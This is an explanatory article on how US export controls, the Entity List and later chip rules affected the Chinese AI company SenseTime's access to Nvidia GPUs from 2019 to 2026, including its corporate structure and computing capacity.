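# SenseTime's access to AI chips under US export controls and sanctions

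## 2019 to 2021: the blacklisting of SenseTime's Beijing subsidiary

SenseTime is a Chinese artificial intelligence company that became known for facial recognition and now trains large AI models in its own data centres. This work needs specialised chips, and for most of the company's history the most powerful ones have come from American designers, mainly Nvidia. In October 2019 the United States put SenseTime's Beijing subsidiary on an export blacklist, and from 2022 it limited sales of advanced AI chips to all of China. SenseTime's ability to buy chips has depended on legal details, including which company in the group a measure names.

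Tang Xiao'ou, a professor who had set up a multimedia laboratory at the Chinese University of Hong Kong in 2001, started SenseTime in 2014 with other members of the lab. SenseTime's *Application Proof*, the draft prospectus it filed in Hong Kong in August 2021, cited a consultancy's finding that the company was Asia's largest AI software company by revenue in 2020. Fortune (2021) reported that SenseTime's face recognition technology, DeepID, brought in the largest share of its income. SenseTime put its accuracy at 99.15%.

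### Chips, training and SenseCore

Software of this kind uses neural networks, which mostly multiply and add large tables of numbers. An AI accelerator, such as one of Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), does thousands of these calculations at once, while an ordinary processor does only a few. Training a model means repeatedly feeding it examples, measuring the error in its answers and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce that error. Training a large model can occupy thousands of linked accelerators for weeks. Running a finished model, called inference, leaves the parameters unchanged and takes much less computing. A single chip in a phone or camera can run a small model. A company that loses access to the most powerful chips therefore tends to have trouble with training first. SenseTime's first chip of its own, whose design was finalized in 2020, was for inference.

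Engineers measure computing power in FLOPS, or floating-point operations per second. One petaFLOPS is a thousand trillion operations a second, and one exaFLOPS is a thousand petaFLOPS. Chips work faster on numbers with fewer bits, so a total means little unless the reader knows how many bits the numbers have. SenseTime reports its capacity for 16-bit numbers (FP16).

SenseCore is SenseTime's computing platform, made up of its data centres and the software that runs them. The company trains its own models there and sells access to customers. At the end of June 2021, SenseCore had 23 computing clusters with more than 20,000 GPUs and a capacity of 1,170 petaFLOPS, or somewhat under 60 trillion operations a second per GPU. Within its first two years on the blacklist, SenseTime was preparing to more than quadruple that capacity. According to *History and Corporate Structure*, a chapter of its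 final prospectus of December 2021, construction of a data centre at Lingang in Shanghai had begun in 2020, with a design capacity of 3,740 petaFLOPS. Lingang was due to open in early 2022 and bring the total to 4,910 petaFLOPS.

### How the Entity List works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls, blacklists foreign parties by adding them to its Entity List. Suppliers then need a licence to provide those parties with goods, software or technology covered by the Export Administration Regulations, which apply well beyond exports from the United States.

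The regulations cover American-made items anywhere in the world, and anything physically in the United States or passing through it. They also cover a foreign-made product if controlled American content makes up too much of its value; for China the threshold is generally 25%. A $10,000 server from a Taiwanese factory is covered if it contains $3,000 worth of controlled American parts, but ordinarily not if it contains $2,000 worth. A part counts as controlled only if it would itself need a licence for the country of destination, so everyday American components do not count towards the total. Some foreign goods, even chips with no American parts, can also be covered because they are the direct product of certain highly controlled American technology or software, or come from a plant that is itself such a product.

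Anyone, American or not, who wants to supply a covered item to a listed company must first apply to BIS for a licence. This applies whether the listed company is the buyer, an intermediary, the final recipient or the user, and it includes transfers between firms inside China. Under SenseTime's entry, BIS presumes that it will refuse a licence, except for a few items that it reviews case by case, such as protective gear against chemical or biological agents. A second *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (July 2020) extended case-by-case review to items for detecting and treating infectious disease and left the rest of SenseTime's terms unchanged. A supplier who ships without a licence is strictly liable, so BIS need not prove intent. A buyer who knowingly takes part can also be liable. In 2021 the maximum civil penalty was the greater of $308,901 and twice the value of the deal,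 and criminal cases carried up to 20 years in prison.

The Bureau of Industry and Security added SenseTime to the Entity List on 9 October 2019, in a rule that listed 28 Chinese entities. The law firm Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Adds 28 Chinese Entities to the Entity List* (2019) counts 20 government bodies, nearly all of them police bureaus in the Xinjiang region, and eight companies, including the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua. SenseTime appeared as "Sense Time". The Commerce Department's stated reason was that the company was implicated in human rights abuses in China's campaign against Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Six months earlier, the New York Times had reported that Chinese authorities used SenseTime's facial recognition software to monitor Uyghurs there. SenseTime told the newspaper that it did not know of anyone using its technology to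 profile them.

The licence requirement covered American goods of every kind, including desktop computers as well as GPUs, because its purpose was to keep them away from a firm that the US government linked to repression. AI training did not figure in that reasoning. The listing did not seem to hurt SenseTime much at first. At the end of May 2020, a reporter for The Wire China (2020) looked into what had happened to the company since the listing and answered, "Not as much as you'd think."

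### Which companies the listing binds

Five days after that article appeared, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rewrote the entry. Its rule of 5 June, *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2020), replaced the heading "Sense Time" with "Beijing Sensetime Technology Development Co., Ltd.", with an address in a Beijing science park. Beijing SenseTime, as the company is known for short, is one of many subsidiaries. The *Definitions* chapter of SenseTime's final prospectus sets out the group's structure. Four companies in the group matter most for the American measures.

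| Company | Incorporated | Place in the group | US blacklist at the end of 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenseTime Group Inc. | Cayman Islands, 2014 | Parent, whose shares trade in Hong Kong | Neither the Entity List nor the investment blacklist, on the company's reading |
| SenseTime Group Limited | Hong Kong, 2014 | Wholly owned, directly under the parent | Treasury's investment blacklist |
| Beijing SenseTime | Mainland China, 2014 | Wholly owned, further down | Entity List |
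| Shanghai SenseTime | Mainland China, 2017 | Wholly owned, further down | Neither, on the company's reading |

SenseTime's American lawyers, Hughes Hubbard & Reed, concluded that the Entity List restrictions applied only to Beijing SenseTime. In their view, suppliers could keep selling covered goods to the parent and sister companies as long as the goods did not reach Beijing SenseTime by any route and it was not a buyer, intermediary or user. On this reading, Shanghai SenseTime could order American GPUs for a data centre in Shanghai.

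Bloomberg News' *Blacklisted China AI Firm Says Just One Unit Subject to Sanction* called this a narrow interpretation, more limited than the general understanding of the blacklisting. The text of the amendment leaves some room for argument. BIS described the change as "adding an additional name" to an existing entry, not as narrowing it, and kept "Sense Time" there as an alias, so a supplier who searched the list for the brand would still find it. BIS changed Hikvision's entry in the same way in the same rule.

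The lawyers have the stronger case, though. BIS uses aliases to help exporters identify a listed entity, and a company's alias does not obviously cover its parent. The June rule also lists the FiberHome group and a FiberHome subsidiary in Nanjing separately, which would be unnecessary if listing a group's head covered its subsidiaries. (BIS extended listings to subsidiaries only in September 2025, with its Affiliates Rule, which has since been suspended.) Any change to an entry also needs a unanimous vote of a committee made up of the departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. None of those departments blocked the wording that put a single subsidiary at the head of the entry, whatever the officials intended.

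A harder question was whether Beijing SenseTime became a "user" of GPUs bought by a sister company if its staff ran training jobs on them. SenseCore served researchers and engineers across the group. SenseTime's compliance programme partly addressed this issue. It barred the other subsidiaries from passing covered items to Beijing SenseTime and provided for controls to keep that company's staff from accessing covered software and technology. In August 2021, almost two years after the listing, SenseTime said it was still "in the process" of putting those access controls in place.

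### What SenseTime told investors

In the same draft prospectus, SenseTime told prospective shareholders that the blacklisting "has not had any material adverse impact on our business". Some suppliers had stopped selling it certain products, but these made up an insignificant part of its spending on hardware and software. Its examples were network switches, desktop computers and software for 3D modelling and design, and did not include GPUs. The disruption affected the whole group, so a few suppliers, or SenseTime's own compliance staff, were evidently more cautious than the lawyers thought necessary.

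A company about to sell shares has an incentive to play down a blacklisting, but its directors are also responsible for what they publish, and SenseTime's funding record is consistent with its account. In July and September 2020, after the blacklisting, SenseTime signed investment rounds totaling $2.3 billion. The price of the second round implied a company value of $13.0 billion, up from $7.6 billion in March 2019. The GPU count is weaker evidence, because the mid-2021 total of 20,000 does not show how many arrived after October 2019.

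In the *Risk Factors* chapter of the final prospectus, SenseTime warned that new technologies might emerge that could improve its computing infrastructure, and that US rules would deny Beijing SenseTime access to them. Substitutes of the same quality at a similar cost might not exist. If the subsidiary stayed on the list for long, the group might be unable to compete in some lines of business, and if the US government went on to target other subsidiaries or the entire group, "significant interruptions" could follow. SenseTime also said it would ask BIS to remove Beijing SenseTime from the list when a suitable opportunity arose. These warnings are consistent with the claim of no material harm, because that claim covered purchases up to the middle of 2021 and the warnings concerned the chips of later years. The warnings assumed that restrictions would be imposed company by company, but the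 2022 limits applied to the whole country.

The surveillance trade publication IPVM examined the draft prospectus and shared its findings with Axios, which published them at the end of September 2021. Axios' *Scoop* reported that Beijing SenseTime owned 68 of the 100 patents that the group considered material to its business. The copyright notice on the company's main website still named Beijing SenseTime in July, but it named Shanghai SenseTime by 20 August, the day of the filing. Chinascope, in a summary of IPVM's article, added that Beijing SenseTime also held most of the key trademarks and that more SenseTime employees on LinkedIn were in Beijing than in any other place.

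These findings show that Beijing SenseTime was more than a shell company, but they do not show a breach of the export controls. The Entity List restricts what the company may receive, and holding patents does not involve receiving American goods. An employee's location on LinkedIn also does not reveal which subsidiary employs them, and Axios itself noted that it was unclear which parts of the business ran through Beijing. The patents do suggest that much of the group's research had at some point gone through the one company that could not lawfully receive American hardware without a licence, so it matters who used the GPUs.

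A Commerce Department spokesperson told Axios that the listing of "Beijing SenseTime" was based on the information available at the time, and that the department continually reviewed whether to add other parties. The spokesperson used the narrow name but neither disputed nor endorsed the lawyers' reading.

### The investment blacklist of December 2021

On 10 December 2021, the day SenseTime had expected to price its share sale, the US Treasury put the group on a second list, the Non-SDN Chinese Military-Industrial Complex Companies List (NS-CMIC List, or investment blacklist). This list bars Americans from buying or selling the publicly traded securities of companies on it. SenseTime called the accusations behind the move "unfounded" and complained of being caught in a geopolitical dispute, The Standard's *SenseTime sale on hold amid US ban* reported. The company postponed the sale and refunded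 retail investors.

Like the earlier listing, the Treasury's designation named a subsidiary. SenseTime's *Supplemental Prospectus*, dated 20 December, identified it as SenseTime Group Limited, the Hong Kong company, which had no publicly traded securities and no plans to issue any. Hughes Hubbard & Reed concluded that Americans could therefore still buy shares in the Cayman parent. SenseTime excluded them from the offering anyway, citing the changeable state of US regulation. Thirteen months later the index provider FTSE Russell, relying on a letter from the Treasury, confirmed that no US sanctions then prevented American investors from holding the shares. The shares rose by as much as 21% in a day, according to IPVM (2023), which blamed a legal loophole.

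The sale went ahead with mainly Chinese money. Large investors who committed in advance took about two thirds of the shares. They included several Shanghai funds and the carmaker SAIC Motor (Fortune, 2021). Trading began on 30 December, 13 days later than planned. The sale raised more than HK$5.77 billion (about $740 million), with shares priced at the bottom of the range, according to *China Top AI Firm SenseTime Soars in Hong Kong Debut* (Li, 2021). The shares closed 7.3% higher on the first day.

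The investment blacklist did not directly affect SenseTime's access to chips. It restricts trade in securities, and the lawyers pointed to Treasury guidance that a designation does not restrict a company's business operations. The measure did not stop American suppliers from selling GPUs even to SenseTime Group Limited, though the Commerce Department still decided whether they needed an export licence. The blacklist could have limited chip purchases indirectly by making it harder to raise money, since data centres are expensive and SenseTime was spending more cash than its operations brought in. But at the end of November 2021 the company still had some 47%, or roughly $2.5 billion, of the approximately $5.2 billion it had raised from private investors since 2015.

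## 2022 to 2024: country-wide chip limits and SenseTime's stock of Nvidia GPUs

For the first eight months of 2022, SenseTime's unlisted companies could still order American GPUs, according to its lawyers' reading of the Entity List. Chen's *The AI Lockout* (2023) reports that in late August the US Commerce Department ordered Nvidia to stop selling the A100, its most important AI chip, to customers in China. The South China Morning Post's *Tech war* reported that the order also covered the A100's successor, the H100, which was not yet on sale.

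In October 2022 BIS turned the order into a general rule. Suppliers now needed a licence to send any chip above certain technical limits to China, including Hong Kong, whoever the buyer was, whereas the Entity List's licence requirement depends on who receives the goods. Even a sale of an A100 to Shanghai SenseTime now needed a licence. The earlier rules still applied to weaker chips.

### How the rule measured a chip

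BIS set one limit on computing power and another on the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. The measure of computing power, which BIS later named total processing performance (TPP), is a simple product:

TPP = operations per second, in trillions × bit length of those operations

The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992, which was above the limit of 4,800. Multiplying by the bit length puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale. For example, the A100 performs 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second, and 624 × 8 is also 4,992.

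The limit on data transfer was 600 gigabytes a second. GPUs that train a large model together have to keep exchanging results, and slow links leave them idle. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, told Chen that BIS had set the two thresholds "exactly where the A100 sits".

A chip needed a licence under the 2022 rule only if it reached both limits, so Nvidia could easily avoid the rule by slowing a chip's data exchange. It made the A800, which calculates about as fast as the A100 but exchanges data a third more slowly, at 400 gigabytes a second. It later modified the H100 in the same way to make the H800. Fortune (2023) described both chips as clever modifications sold under new names. Nvidia said on an earnings call in late 2022 that sales of alternative products in China had largely made up for the lost A100 and H100 business (transcript in StatementDog's *輝達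 (NVDA) 2023 Q3 法說會逐字稿*).

For a company like SenseTime, the A800 was a tolerable substitute. Its slower links between chips make large training runs less efficient, but Heim doubted that this mattered as much as people said, because computing had historically depended mainly on raw performance.

### Reports of indirect purchases

In March 2023 the Financial Times reported that Chinese AI companies under US sanctions were still obtaining restricted chips. They rented them from cloud providers and other third parties or bought them through subsidiaries in China, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Chinese AI Groups Use Cloud Services To Evade US Chip Export Controls*. Employees of iFlytek, a speech recognition company blacklisted in the same month as SenseTime, said that it rented A100s. SenseTime had bought equipment through subsidiaries not on the blacklist, according to ForkLog's *Media*,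 a summary of the same article. SenseTime said that it complied with trade laws.

*Addressing Gaps in U.S. Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the allegation more strongly, saying that SenseTime was accused of using intermediaries to buy banned American components. But whether a purchase needed a licence depended on the chip and the date. On the lawyers' reading, Shanghai SenseTime needed no licence to buy an A100 in early 2022 if it kept the chip away from Beijing SenseTime. In 2023 it needed one for the same purchase, but still not for an A800. Without the model and date of each purchase, the report does not establish a breach.

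### The October 2023 rule and the H20

On 17 October 2023 BIS removed data-transfer speed from its criteria for restricting chips. Any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence, including the A800 and H800. ChannelNews' *Is China’s AI Company, SenseTime, Dead In The Water?* noted that the new restrictions also covered foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. SenseTime's subsidiaries abroad therefore could not buy the chips freely either.

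BIS added a second measure, performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres), to cover smaller chips that a buyer could combine. The chip analysts at SemiAnalysis gave the main thresholds as 5.92 for a ban and 3.2 for a licence, with further tiers according to performance. The density test covered even the L4, a small Nvidia GPU far less powerful than an A100. The law firm Simpson Thacher (2023) described a lighter procedure for chips that fall between free sale and a full licence, in which the supplier notifies BIS and waits up to 25 days to learn whether it may ship.

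Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit under the new limits. It performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, less than half the A100's. A stricter density limit would have applied at a TPP of 2,400. The H20's density is only about 2.9 because Nvidia used a large chip and limited its computing power.

| Nvidia chip | TPP (approx.) | Data transfer, gigabytes a second | Licence for China from October 2022 | Licence for China from October 2023 |
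|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Not yet on sale | No, until April 2025 |

The Institute for Progress paper *The H20 Problem* describes the H20 as optimized for inference. Companies could still train models on it, but they needed several H20s to do arithmetic as fast as one H800.

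### Who stockpiled

Both rules gave Chinese companies a reason to buy early. In September 2022, industry insiders told the South China Morning Post that they expected companies to stockpile Nvidia chips before the ban took full effect the next year. The carmaker Xpeng said it already had years of reserves.

Nvidia and its customers had less time in 2023. The October rule was due to take effect after 30 days, and Nvidia was trying to deliver some of its 2024 orders before then, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized by Fortune (2023). On 24 October, Nvidia disclosed that the US government had put the rule into force immediately for the A100, A800, H100, H800 and L40S. TMTPost's *US Asks Nvidia to Immediately Stop Export AI Chip to China* reported that Tencent and ByteDance had bought large quantities of H800s that had not arrived.

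Some companies had evidently bought chips in time. In November 2023 BNN Bloomberg reported that Tencent had enough to continue development and that the start-up 01.AI had enough for 18 months. It also reported that Kuaishou had 10,000 A800s, a figure from a Morningstar analyst who cited a meeting. The largest reported effort came later, when ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent asked Nvidia for around a million H20s before the United States cut off shipments in April 2025, according to KrASIA's *ByteDance, Alibaba, and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips*.

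No comparable figure for SenseTime is known from the company or from journalists. The closest evidence is an October 2023 Financial Times article, which ChannelNews retold. In it, an unnamed AI investor said that SenseTime could "never buy another Nvidia chip". The company answered that it took "a proactive approach to secure our supply chain", which could equally mean a stockpile, Chinese chips or partners with their own GPUs. The investor was wrong about the H20, which SenseTime's unlisted companies could still buy. ChannelNews also reports that AI start-ups were eager to use SenseTime's A100s, which is one of the few public references to a specific GPU model in its data centres.

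SenseTime's GPU count shows no obvious rush to buy. In March 2023 the company reported 5,000 petaFLOPS, close to the 4,910 it had planned before the chip limits, so its growth up to then may have followed that plan. Over the next five months, when it could legally buy A800s, it added only about 3,000 GPUs. Uninstalled chips would not appear in that count. But a SenseTime manager, Jiang Qin, said during the large-model boom that AI servers were scarce and would stay so into the following year, according to AAStocks' *商湯科技(00020.HK)料算力服務器供應緊張延續至明年*. SenseTime was renting out computing power at the time, so it had an interest in saying this.

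### SenseCore's reported size

The table shows the capacity SenseTime reported for SenseCore and the average per GPU calculated from it. A dash means that no GPU count accompanied the capacity figure.

| Date | GPUs | PetaFLOPS | Average per GPU, trillion operations a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | More than 20,000 | 1,170 | Under 59 |
| December 2021 | – | 1,170 | – |
| March 2023 | 27,000 | 5,000 | 185 |
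| August 2023 | About 30,000 | About 6,000 | 200 |
| December 2023 | – | 6,800 | – |
| March 2024 | 45,000 | 12,000 | 267 |
| August 2024 | 54,000 | More than 20,000 | 370 |
| March 2025 | – | 23,000 | – |

The 2023 figures come from SenseTime's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended December 31, 2022*, its interim presentation *2023中期业绩简报* (2023), and a page on its website. The 2024 figures come from its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended December 31, 2023* and *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2024* (2024). The last row comes from its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended December 31, 2024*.

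The results for 2023 list the 12,000 petaFLOPS as an achievement of that year, but a separate SenseTime (2024) release dates it to the first quarter of 2024. SenseCore had 6,800 petaFLOPS at the end of 2023, so about 70% of the 23,000 came after the October 2023 rule. SenseTime had expected a higher total of 25,000 by the end of 2024, according to the same release.

SenseCore's average computing power per GPU rose more than sixfold in three years, so its newer chips were much more powerful than its old ones. The newer chips are harder to identify. About 13,500 A100s and 13,500 GPUs with the 2021 average performance would produce the 5,000 petaFLOPS of March 2023, but so would many other mixtures. SenseTime must also have retired older GPUs or changed how it counted, because it gained 3,830 petaFLOPS between June 2021 and March 2023 while adding fewer than 7,000 GPUs. That is nearly 550 trillion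 operations a second for each added GPU, compared with 312 trillion for an A100.

The figures for 2024 are stranger. From March to August, SenseCore gained 9,000 GPUs and at least 8,000 petaFLOPS, or nearly 900 trillion operations a second per added GPU. An H20 performs 148 trillion, and of the Nvidia chips in the table above, only the H100 and H800 come close, at about 990 trillion. SenseTime or its partners may have switched on H800s bought before October 2023. They may also have replaced old GPUs with new ones, which would raise the capacity without raising the count. Or the units may have changed, because a chip's 8-bit speed is typically double its 16-bit speed and these announcements do not give the bit length beside the totals.

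SenseTime may also have started counting Chinese chips as GPUs. In its results for 2023, it said that SenseCore now offered customers Huawei's Ascend chips and those of another Chinese designer, Cambricon. If the 45,000 GPUs include these, the average combines Nvidia's chips with Chinese ones and can't be used to distinguish them.

### Capacity owned and capacity operated

SenseTime does not own all of this hardware. In its 2024 results, SenseTime distinguishes "proprietary ownership", with Lingang as the example, from an "operating" model. Under the operating model, it works with China's three big telecom operators, asset management platforms and local partners in more than ten cities. It contributes operating expertise, moves software onto the local machines and manages customers. SenseCore "operated" a total of 23,000 petaFLOPS across the two models, but SenseTime does not say how much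 falls under each.

Lingang's design capacity of 3,740 petaFLOPS would be 16% of that total, though SenseTime may have enlarged the site since it opened. The company spent 5.6 billion yuan (roughly $770 million) on the first phase, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *SenseTime eyes explosive GAI growth* (2024).

Much of the later growth probably came from partners. SenseTime's capital spending, excluding a one-time investment in an office building, fell by 20% in 2023. Yet SenseCore's capacity more than doubled between March 2023 and March 2024, and the company added computing sites in Shanghai, Shenzhen, Guangzhou, Fuzhou, Jinan and Chongqing. If SenseTime had bought all those GPUs itself, its spending would have had to rise. SenseTime said that the mixed model saved capital and helped it respond to rapid changes in the supply chain.

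This makes SenseCore's growth a poor measure of SenseTime's own access to Nvidia chips. When a telecom operator's data centre joins the network, the petaFLOPS total rises even though SenseTime has bought no chips. The operator still needed a licence for any restricted chip it imported after the rules took effect, but it could have bought its GPUs before then.

SenseTime also shares the capacity with customers. In early 2023, eight of them were using 7,000 of the 27,000 GPUs for their own large models, which left at most 20,000 for SenseTime's research and its other customers.

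### The hardware behind SenseNova

SenseTime launched SenseNova, its family of large AI models, in April 2023. According to the company's press release, in AAP's *SenseTime Launches "SenseNova" Foundation Model Sets and AI Computing Systems*, its SenseCore platform had 27,000 GPUs and 5,000 petaFLOPS of computing power. SenseTime had trained its foundation models on SenseCore, according to Startup Recipe's repost of the release. By then a single training job could use up to 4,000 GPUs. A year later SenseTime reported linked clusters of up to 10,000 GPUs, which could train for more than 30 days without interruption.

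In 2024 SenseTime said it had developed SenseNova from version 1.0 to version 5.5 "with the support of tens of thousands of GPUs". The figure covers about a year and a half of work on several models, not one training run, and SenseTime did not identify the chips in that statement.

SenseTime very probably trained its early SenseNova models on Nvidia GPUs, mostly A100s or older chips from before the August 2022 order. It had already built a language model with more than 100 billion parameters when it published its 2022 results in March 2023. The A800 had been available for only a few months by then, and SenseTime did not report adding Ascend and Cambricon chips to SenseCore until the following year's results. Chen lists SenseTime among Nvidia's customers.

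The best clue for later versions is in SenseTime's results for 2024, which say that SenseCore had achieved training with FP8, an 8-bit number format that roughly doubles a chip's speed if its circuits support it. The A100 and A800 lack that support. Nvidia introduced the format in its data-centre chips with the H100 generation, which includes the H800 and H20, and few Chinese chips supported it at the time. SenseCore therefore probably had some Nvidia chips of that generation by March 2025. They could have been H800s from before October 2023, H20s from after it, or both.

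## 2025 and 2026: US rules on affiliates, China-specific chips and rented computing power

In early 2025 SenseTime still had lawful ways to use American AI accelerators. The Entity List named only one company in the group, so the others could buy Nvidia's H20, which was just below the export limits for China. To use more powerful chips, a Chinese company could rent them in a data centre abroad. By the end of 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had changed its rules on affiliates, China-specific chips and rented computing power, although it had suspended one of the changes.

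### The Affiliates Rule

On 29 September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties together own at least 50%, directly or indirectly. BIS issued the rule, *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (the Affiliates Rule), to stop listed companies from setting up new firms to buy on their behalf.

In one of BIS's examples, one listed company owns 35% of a firm and another owns 15%. Their stakes add up to 50%, so the rule covers the firm, which faces the stricter of the two owners' restrictions. BIS treats a covered firm as if it were itself listed, so the rule also covers a second firm half-owned by the first, even though the listed companies' indirect stake in it is only 25%.

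The rule extends to companies that a listed company owns. SenseTime's listed company, Beijing SenseTime, is a subsidiary, so the rule would cover any company in which it holds at least half the shares, but not its Cayman parent. Shanghai SenseTime would fall under the rule only if it had a listed owner, because sharing a parent with a listed company is not enough.

SenseTime could also keep the rule from applying to a company by moving that company's shares from Beijing SenseTime to another part of the group. BIS could respond by listing the company by name, which requires only a majority vote of the committee in charge of the list.

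Suppliers would still ask the parent and sister companies more questions. BIS told exporters to treat shared directors and other signs of control as a "red flag" and check whether the goods might end up with the listed company. The parent has such ties because it owns all of Beijing SenseTime. A red flag does not by itself create a licence requirement, but some suppliers stopped selling certain products to SenseTime after 2019 even without such a warning.

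BIS's explanation of the change also cleared up much of the older argument about SenseTime's entry. BIS wrote that under the previous standard, restrictions applied to a legally distinct affiliate only if BIS had listed it separately. SenseTime's American lawyers had read the list the same way in 2021.

The rule was in force for six weeks, during which a temporary licence allowed some dealings with affiliates. In November 2025 BIS suspended it for a year, with *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025). A year later, BIS extended the suspension by two months, to 10 January 2027, with *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), but gave no reason for the short period. Until then, the Entity List restrictions apply to Beijing SenseTime but not to the separate companies it owns.

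### The H20 and the H200

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. Nvidia said in July it expected to receive licences. At the end of that month China's internet regulator summoned the company over alleged security risks in the chip.

In January 2026 the US relaxed its export policy on the H200, which has nearly seven times the TPP of the H20. The H200 has the same computing power as the H100 but more and faster memory. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials now review license applications case by case instead of presuming refusal. The change covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

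The conditions require the chip to be on sale in the United States and limit shipments to China to half of those to American customers. An independent American laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the country. The H20 meets the technical limits but probably not these conditions, because Nvidia made it for the Chinese market.

The US government also takes 25% of H200 sales, according to China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). The law firm Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the United States raised tariffs on chips of the same performance at the same time. The government presumably collects its share through the tariff, since chips made in Taiwan have to enter the United States for testing.

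For SenseTime, the conditions about companies on the Entity List matter most. The applicant must certify that no listed party takes part in the transaction or will get remote access to the chips. A buyer that rents out computing power, as SenseTime does, also must not give a listed party remote access to any algorithm trained on the chips.

If Shanghai SenseTime obtained a licence for H200s and trained a SenseNova model on them, it would have to keep Beijing SenseTime's staff from logging in to the machines or using the finished model remotely. The H200 terms thus settle the older question of whether Beijing SenseTime's staff could run jobs on a sister company's GPUs, but only for the chips they cover. These restrictions would be awkward for SenseTime, which had registered most of its important patents in Beijing SenseTime's name.

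Two further conditions would affect SenseTime's business with customers. The applicant must give BIS a list of the Chinese users expected to rent the chips. A company that rents out the chips also may not share the parameters of a model trained on them with anyone the licence does not name, unless BIS agrees. That would seem to rule out releasing such a model for public download.

The new policy applies only to chips going to users in China. BIS still presumes it will refuse licences for sales to Chinese-headquartered companies elsewhere, so SenseTime would have a better chance of getting H200s for Shanghai than for Singapore. In May 2026 BIS reminded exporters that sales to Chinese companies' foreign branches and subsidiaries had needed a licence since 2023, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) explains.

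There were obstacles besides American approval. China Money Network wrote in November 2026 that Beijing was reportedly hesitant to buy H200s while China's own chip industry was advancing, and that the US conditions had complicated approvals. The research firm Rhodium Group argues in *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) that Beijing is deliberately trying to do without American chips in order to become self-reliant. In its forecast that November, Nvidia assumed no data-centre computing revenue from China, though it may have been cautious.

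There is no public confirmation that SenseTime received H20s after April 2025 or H200s at any time. BIS does not publish its decisions on individual licences, so a purchase could have gone unreported. The supply could stop again. In one of Rhodium Group's two main scenarios, Washington withdraws the H200 licences.

### The remote access rule

Renting chips avoided most of these conditions. BIS concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not subject to its export rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A company in Shanghai could therefore use Nvidia's best chips in Malaysia if the data centre's owner was not Chinese and had obtained the chips lawfully.

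On 19 November 2026 BIS restricted this route with a new rule. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the BIS press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a BIS rule, requires a supplier to get a licence for advanced AI chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to certain companies. These are companies headquartered in Macau, or in China or another country under a US arms embargo, and companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in any of these places. BIS reviews applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media, but that exemption would not help SenseTime train SenseNova.

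This test covers the whole SenseTime group. It depends on where the headquarters are, so the parent's incorporation in the Cayman Islands makes no difference. It also doesn't matter whether SenseTime's headquarters are in Hong Kong or on the mainland. US export rules count Hong Kong as part of China, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes. A foreign subsidiary of SenseTime would also fall under the rule. The lawyers' distinction between Beijing SenseTime and its sister companies is useful under the Entity List but has no effect here.

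### How much computing power is "significant"

BIS set the threshold at a combined TPP of 12,000,000. An H100 has a TPP of roughly 15,830, so the limit in H100s is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,830 ≈ 758

A data centre could provide Chinese companies with up to 758 H100s, which have a combined TPP of 11,999,140, without crossing the threshold. The limit is about 2,400 chips for A100s and about 330 for Nvidia's newer B200s, which have a TPP of roughly 36,000 each.

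The threshold is equivalent to 750 petaFLOPS of 16-bit computing, the unit SenseTime uses, or about 3% of the 23,000 petaFLOPS SenseCore had in March 2025. With that amount, SenseTime could run finished models for many customers and train small ones. But in 2023 it could already use 4,000 GPUs for a single training job. If those were A100s, their combined TPP was about 20 million, well over the threshold.

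A customer cannot avoid the threshold by spreading its work over several sites alone, because BIS adds up the chips in data centres that share resources and work as a unified whole. Two linked sites with 400 H100s each would together exceed the threshold, although neither would alone. Unlinked sites count separately, and Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider whether to separate the computing they provide to Chinese companies from the rest. The firm also recommends that the industry consider commenting on the threshold and how chips are counted. Comments are due by 19 January 2027.

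### Existing services and legal disputes

The rule also covers chips that are already installed. A data centre operator that was providing significant computing power to Chinese companies before the rule appeared must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". The operator, not its Chinese customer, has to apply to BIS, so if SenseTime were renting above the threshold, it would depend on the operator's willingness to apply.

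BIS is most open to legal challenge on this point. Its regulations treat a change in an item's use or user within a foreign country as a transfer, so BIS has an argument when a data centre starts serving Chinese companies after the rule. The argument looks weaker for a service that was already running, because neither the use nor the user has changed. Morrison Foerster call BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier arrangements of this kind significant but contestable. If such rentals were already unlawful, BIS's statements in 2009 and 2014 are hard to explain.

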